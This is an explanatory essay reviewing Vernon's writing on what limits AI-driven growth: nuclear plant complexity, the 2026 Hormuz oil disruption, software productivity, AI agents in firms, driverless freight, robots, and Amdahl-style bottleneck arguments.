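Nuclear plants can also run day and night, but they are expensive, and many technology enthusiasts blame excessive regulation. In his October 2025 post *What Would You Do?*, Vernon agreed that better rules would help but said that outsiders greatly underestimate how complicated the plants are. A nuclear plant employs 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and he attributed only part of that difference to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

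Much of a nuclear plant's complexity comes from the physics. Operators can stop the chain reaction, but the used fuel keeps giving off heat, so the plant must be able to cool it through any disaster. Neutrons from the reactor damage metal and can make it radioactive. High-pressure valves, for example, often contain a hard cobalt alloy. Tiny pieces rub off and travel through the reactor, where neutrons turn the cobalt into a dangerous source of gamma rays. Engineers have to choose between leaky valves and a radiation hazard for the staff.

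A reactor's safety is also hard to verify because thousands of parts can interact and estimates of radiation doses depend heavily on the assumptions. A solar inverter, by contrast, can carry its safety rules in software that a small team writes once and copies into every unit. Vernon describes a startup's chief executive and two nuclear engineers arguing over how dangerous it would be to handle some spent fuel. One engineer calculated that the fuel would deliver a fatal dose in 90 seconds, and the other put the time as low as 85 milliseconds.

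Vernon outlined two possible reforms of nuclear regulation. Plant operators could run their own regulator, with government backing to punish bad performers, which would mostly help existing designs. A more radical plan from Jack Devanney, who founded the reactor company Thorcon, would require private accident insurance, fix compensation in advance and surround large plants with an empty zone two to five kilometers wide. It would also assume that low doses of radiation do much less harm than is assumed in current rules, a claim Vernon says he is not qualified to judge. He thinks such a change in how plants prove their safety is more likely to cut costs than another attempt at an exotic reactor.

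Nuclear power's defenders reply that it was once cheap. The Abundance Institute (2025) points to Connecticut Yankee, a 1960s plant of around 600 megawatts that took about five years to build and cost about $1 billion in today's money. That is roughly $1,700 per kilowatt, a quarter of what Fervo is paying. The institute blames the rise in costs since then on rules that treat every dose of radiation as harmful and require ever lower exposure.

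This is strong evidence that physics alone does not make reactors expensive to build, but it does not show what a plant would cost under safety standards the public would accept today. More evidence may come soon, because a presidential order has led the NRC to start more than 25 new rulemakings, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). But even at Connecticut Yankee's pace, a reactor started in late 2026 would open in late 2031, too late for the data centers companies want by 2030.

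### Oil and the Strait of Hormuz

Fuel supplies are also vulnerable to war. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the price of oil jumped 8% to about $78 a barrel. Goldman Sachs' head of oil research said this meant traders expected about four weeks of disruption (Fortune, 2026). Four weeks later, the Strait of Hormuz, the Persian Gulf's outlet to the ocean, was still closed to most ships.

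On March 28 Vernon predicted that the disruption could last no more than one to two years. He meant that supply and demand would balance again by then, even if the strait stayed closed. He estimated the shortage at 16.5 million barrels a day, after setting aside 3.5 million barrels of products that are easier to replace, and listed what could fill it:

| Millions of barrels a day | March 2026 | After one to two years |
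|---|---|---|
| Pipelines around the strait, and Iran's own shipments | 8 | 9.5 |
| Emergency reserves | 4 | 0 |
| New production outside the Gulf | 0 | 3 |
| Electric and gas-powered vehicles, and more efficient freight | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Working from home | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Making chemicals from coal and gas | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drone delivery | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remaining balance | −0.25 | +1.5 |

The early figures depend heavily on reserves, which Vernon thought would last about a year at that rate. The later ones require carmakers, oil producers and pipeline owners to expand quickly. The Payne Institute's *End of the Uncontested Sea* gives a less confident assessment of the pipelines, which take years to enlarge and which Iran could attack.

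By July the standoff had lasted months longer than traders had forecast, but most of the period Vernon had forecast was still ahead. In *Hormuz*, Arbogast argued that the pipelines and other changes in the flow of oil were weakening Iran's position. But commentators were also discussing a sustained American blockade of Iranian oil. Vernon had assumed that the United States would let Iran keep shipping about 2 million barrels a day. Without that oil, the surplus of 1.5 million barrels a day that he forecast for later would become a shortage of half a million.

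## How far do factories, freight and organizations limit growth from AI?

Power and chips limit how much AI the world can run. Its effect on the rest of the economy depends on companies, factories and freight, which have been slow to benefit from earlier digital technology. Productivity has grown slowly since the 1970s, apart from a short burst around 2000, even though software spread almost everywhere. In *Software's Impact on Productivity* (August 2021), Vernon blamed the complexity of ordinary work. A program does exactly what its instructions specify, so a programmer has to spell out details that a person would fill in without thinking. Teachers demonstrate this by following pupils' sandwich instructions literally, for example by putting the whole jar on the bread when a pupil says to put peanut butter on it.

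Companies automate the easy cases first. The remaining cases are rarer and take more code, so each new piece of software achieves less. Vernon told Patel that this is why software has not produced runaway productivity growth.

Vernon calls software mostly a "management technology". Companies gain from it, as they did from the assembly line, only when they reorganize their work around it, and competitors find that reorganization hard to copy. The economy benefits as the best companies slowly take customers from the rest. Amazon, for example, opened in 1994 and still had less than 10% of retail sales in 2020.

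Software also achieves little if a company installs it in the wrong place. Vernon's example is the Pullman Company, which made railcars in a factory with 35 departments. In 1916 many of these departments were waiting for parts from the brass works, and workers from elsewhere in the factory kept pestering its staff. Pullman made every department request its parts on detailed forms, and the brass works' administrative staff grew from seven managers to 47 clerks. The savings on each railcar paid for the extra clerks many times over, because the brass works had been the bottleneck. A faster machine in another department would not have increased the factory's output.

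Language models have weakened part of Vernon's argument. In 2021 he could fairly write that neural networks had few uses outside niches and couldn't handle unfamiliar situations. Today's models follow instructions in plain English and fill in many missing details, but they still lack information that a company has never written down.

### Where a factory keeps its knowledge

A company can store knowledge outside its workers' heads. The car-plant study that Vernon cited in the interview mostly supports his claim that the production line holds much of it. *Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012) reports that when the plant added a second shift, the new workers started with fewer defects than the first shift had. The same operations went wrong most often on both shifts, and absences affected the defect rate only slightly. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013)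 concludes that workers were important in acquiring the knowledge but did not retain most of it.

Picker reports that average defects at the car plant halved with each tenfold increase in total production, which works out to a fall of about 19% per doubling. Solar panel prices have followed a similar learning curve. AI might help engineers find faults sooner, but many faults would still appear only once a new plant was running.

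### How companies could use AI agents

Vernon (2024) wrote in *Integrating AI Agents into Companies* that an AI model can finish a competent person's day of work in a few minutes if it has the necessary context. Models often lack that context. They can miss social cues, misunderstand who decides what, and know little about the physical workplace. A new employee learns these things by asking colleagues, but an agent that has to wait for a colleague's answer loses its main advantage, speed.

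Vernon's first remedy is to write down far more of what a company knows, which he compares to programming in ordinary language. AI can do much of the writing. His second is to replace most reviews with standards the company approves in advance. Agents would draft the requirements and tests for each specialty before the work began. Work that passed the tests would be released without a sign-off, first to a few users and then to more, while the company watched for unusual numbers of errors.

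He also wants agents to be able to stop work, as Toyota's workers can. When its uncertainty passed a set threshold, an agent would stop and ask a person, much as Waymo's driverless taxis request help from human operators in unclear situations. Staff would have to answer within seconds or minutes, then fix the cause so that the question did not come up again. Most routine meetings would disappear.

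Vernon cares so much about waiting because it limits how much time faster work can save. Suppose a project involves ten days of work and ten days of waiting for approvals. An agent that works 100 times faster than a person shortens the project from 20 days to just over ten. Removing the approvals as well shortens it to a few hours.

The weak point is that agents have to recognize when they are unsure. A confidently wrong agent will not stop to ask, and its work will pass if another agent wrote the tests with the same misunderstanding. The people on call could also become a bottleneck. If 1,000 agents each stopped once an hour with a question that took three minutes to answer, the company would need 50 people answering without a break.

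Vernon expects slower gains in physical work. A robot arm will not do a task 100 times faster than a person, though a manager can add more arms without much extra training or coordination. An AI agent can suggest faster ways to assemble a house, but its advice will probably be too vague to make a difference until robots and builders supply better data. Permits also become a bigger obstacle as everything around them speeds up. He thinks the whole change will probably take decades.

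### Driverless freight and the price of a phone case

Vernon expects logistics robots to matter much more than production robots. In a July 2025 post, he writes that a van driver with 500 pounds of parcels costs about as much as a truck driver with 30 tons of freight. The van driver costs roughly 120 times as much per pound. Freight companies therefore try to fill large trucks and send goods through warehouses where workers unload, sort and reload them.

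Removing the driver would make small loads affordable to ship. In *AI's Impact on the Physical World*, Vernon proposes a small electric vehicle, built on the same platform as Tesla's Cybercab taxi, that would carry a single pallet straight to the customer. He had recently paid $376 to have a pallet delivered from about 450 miles away. At 10 cents a mile, the same delivery in his vehicle would cost $45, close to the roughly $40 per pallet for a full semi-truck driving point to point. The small vehicle could also drive into a shop or factory, avoiding several forklift moves at $3 to $5 each.

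He then works out the cost of delivering a $9 phone case. It costs perhaps 50 cents to make and about $6 to get to the customer, including Amazon's fees, packing, shipping and spare stock. In the new system, a pallet vehicle would carry the case between regions, drones would move it between pallets at sorting hubs, and another drone would fly it to the customer's home.

| Step | Assumptions | Cost per case |
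|---|---|---|
| Handling at four hubs | One minute of drone time at each, at $2.50 an hour | $0.17 |
| 500 miles by road | $0.10 a mile, with 500 cases on the pallet | $0.10 |
| Flight to a home 8 miles away | $0.03 a mile, there and back | $0.48 |
| Total | | $0.75 |

Delivery would take 12 to 13 hours and save a little over $5. A robot that loaded the cases or changed the molds might save a few cents, about a hundredth as much.

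The drone flight accounts for most of the new cost, and its assumed price is the furthest from today's. When Vernon wrote, drone deliveries cost between $4 and $60. Manna, the cheapest operator, thought $1 was a reasonable goal. The total would be $1.27 if the last leg cost $1, but if it cost $4, the total would be $4.27, a saving of less than a third from the original $6. His figure also requires one person to supervise thousands of drones, reusable containers instead of boxes, and fully automated loading at hubs. The cost of the road leg depends more on how full the pallet is than on the price per mile. With 50 cases instead of 500, it would be $1 per case.

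Driverless freight is less advanced than this plan requires. Aurora began hauling goods in driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, but those are full-size trucks, which still need warehouses to combine and split their loads. American drone companies have also struggled to get permission to fly beyond an operator's sight. In February 2026 Vernon said the old rule effectively banned such flights and that regulators were correcting it only slowly, through waivers and new rules.

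Vernon says automated logistics will heavily affect a third of GDP. Logistics makes up about 10% of GDP, and the rest of that third is in retail, wholesale trade, manufacturing and construction. If better logistics saved as much as the whole country now spends on logistics, output would rise by roughly 10%, not by a third. Spread over ten years, that would lift growth from, say, 2% a year to 3%. As with cheaper energy, a one-time cost cut raises the level of output, so growth would then fall back to 2% unless the economy found a similar cut every decade.

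### Why Vernon doubts factory robots

Tesla tried to build a highly automated factory for its Model 3 in 2017. *How to Build a Giant Carmaker* (Vernon 2021) recounts how one complicated robot repeatedly stopped the line by failing to place a fiberglass mat on the battery pack. Tesla then tested the car with and without the mat and found no difference in cabin noise, so the part was unnecessary. In 2018 the company set up a second assembly line in a tent in three weeks, using discarded conveyor belts and very few robots. Almost from the start, its labor per car and number of defects were similar to those of the automated line. Vernon, who has owned Tesla stock since 2014, concluded that a company should simplify a product before automating its production.

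"Speed Can Reindustrialize America", Vernon's February 2026 post on custom parts, uses the same reasoning to explain why China installs so many more robots than the United States even though Chinese wages are lower. China has many underemployed engineering graduates who can program and maintain robot arms, while American engineers have better job offers. For a shop that makes small batches, an arm can lose money if it needs new programming more than a few times a year.

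Vernon expects more from software that takes over a shop's office work. He thinks a fully digitized shop with enough orders could keep its machines busy nearly all the time and make five to ten times as many parts per machine as many small shops do today. But the software takes a lot of work to write. SendCutSend, the sheet-metal company he admires, has millions of lines of code that cover only its own operations. He thinks AI makes it practical for small teams to write similar software for harder processes, such as machining, casting and welding. He has invested in four of the young companies he lists, so he stands to gain if he is right.

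Cheaper programming should also weaken Vernon's objection to robot arms, since his main warning is about the cost of programmers. He accepts that cheaper programming will make the arms more productive, but still wants companies to automate their office work first. That is good advice for a shop with long paperwork delays, but less relevant to one that has already removed them.

Vernon is more hopeful about robots in construction. In his 2023 post on house building, he puts the labor in a modern house at 1,500 to 5,000 hours. The site is empty most of the time because of nights, weekends and scheduling gaps. A humanoid robot could work around the clock and switch from carpentry to plumbing without waiting for another contractor. Vernon estimates that 100 robots could build most houses in a day. At human speed, they would do 2,400 hours of work in that time, which is enough for a smaller house,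 but the largest would take about two days.

The price would fall much less than the building time. Construction accounts for about 60% of the cost of a new home, and half of that is labor, so cutting labor costs by 80% would save about 24% of the total. Builders would also need inspectors who could keep up, perhaps by watching the robots' video, and permits that took no longer to get than the house took to build. Reframe Systems, featured in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 150* (2026), is already trying a different approach that combines automation with local fabrication of homes.

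### Could robots build their way past the bottlenecks?

These delays are the basis of a common argument against explosive growth:

1. AI will speed up some tasks enormously, but others much less, such as pouring concrete or obtaining a permit.
2. The economy needs both kinds of task, and more of one cannot replace the other. A thousand new house designs do not make up for a missing roof.
3. As the fast tasks get quicker and cheaper, the slow ones take up a growing share of the time and cost.
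4. Nobody will be able to speed up the slow tasks quickly.

If all four are true, the slow tasks will eventually set the pace of growth. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate the effect. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the original work by a factor of *s*, and the steps follow one another, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI does half of a job instantly, the whole job goes only twice as fast, and if it does 90%, ten times as fast. Once AI is fast, the total speedup depends more on the share of the work it cannot do than on how fast it is.

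People who expect explosive growth usually reject the fourth premise. They argue that robots could do the slow physical work too, including building more robots and factories. The research group Forethought calls the result an "industrial explosion". Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted.

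Today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less. If robots can do all the work, investment can produce the workers as well as the machines. Suppose that robot-run industry could build the equivalent of all its own equipment in *T* years if it made nothing else. If it devotes a share *s* of its output to this, and a share *d* of its equipment wears out each year, then:

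yearly growth = *s* ÷ *T* − *d*

If 80% of output is reinvested and 10% of equipment wears out each year, industry would grow by 30% a year with *T* at two years, but by only 6% with *T* at five. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly an industry could copy itself. The copying time has to include mines, power stations and chip factories as well as robot assembly, and a missing part or late permit anywhere in the chain can lengthen it. Cheap freight and quick custom parts would shorten every round of copying, so they could affect growth more than one-time savings would.

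Vernon comes close to this reply when he estimates 11 million new robots a year. At $20,000 each, they would bring in half the revenue of the car industry and contain about a fifteenth as much material. He notes that companies such as Ford, General Motors and Tesla took a decade or two to reach similar scale. Robot production would also have to keep growing. At 10% growth a year, it would reach about 28 million robots a year after ten years, not counting replacements for worn-out robots. A labor force growing by 10% a year would raise output by perhaps 6% a year if nothing else changed, or by about 10% if buildings and machines grew as fast.

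In 2026, AI has progressed especially fast in mathematics and AI research, while most other businesses have been slower to turn it into profit. Mathematicians can check a proof on a computer, without shipping goods, making molds or getting building permits. We would expect this pattern if the bottleneck argument were right, but also if the reply to it were right, because robots cannot yet build and run factories on their own. A better test would be how long it takes to build a robot factory, and whether that time falls as robots do more of the work.

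Vernon is optimistic about growth because he traces most delays to paperwork, scheduling, expensive drivers and permits, all of which people could change. With enough capable robots, he thinks developers might build a one-gigawatt solar farm in a few days, and a rural county on the Great Plains could become as grand as Dubai within months. Once builders can move that quickly, he expects places to compete by offering faster permits. All of this depends on robots with good motor skills and reliable software, and in 2023 he said it was hard to predict when anyone would build them.
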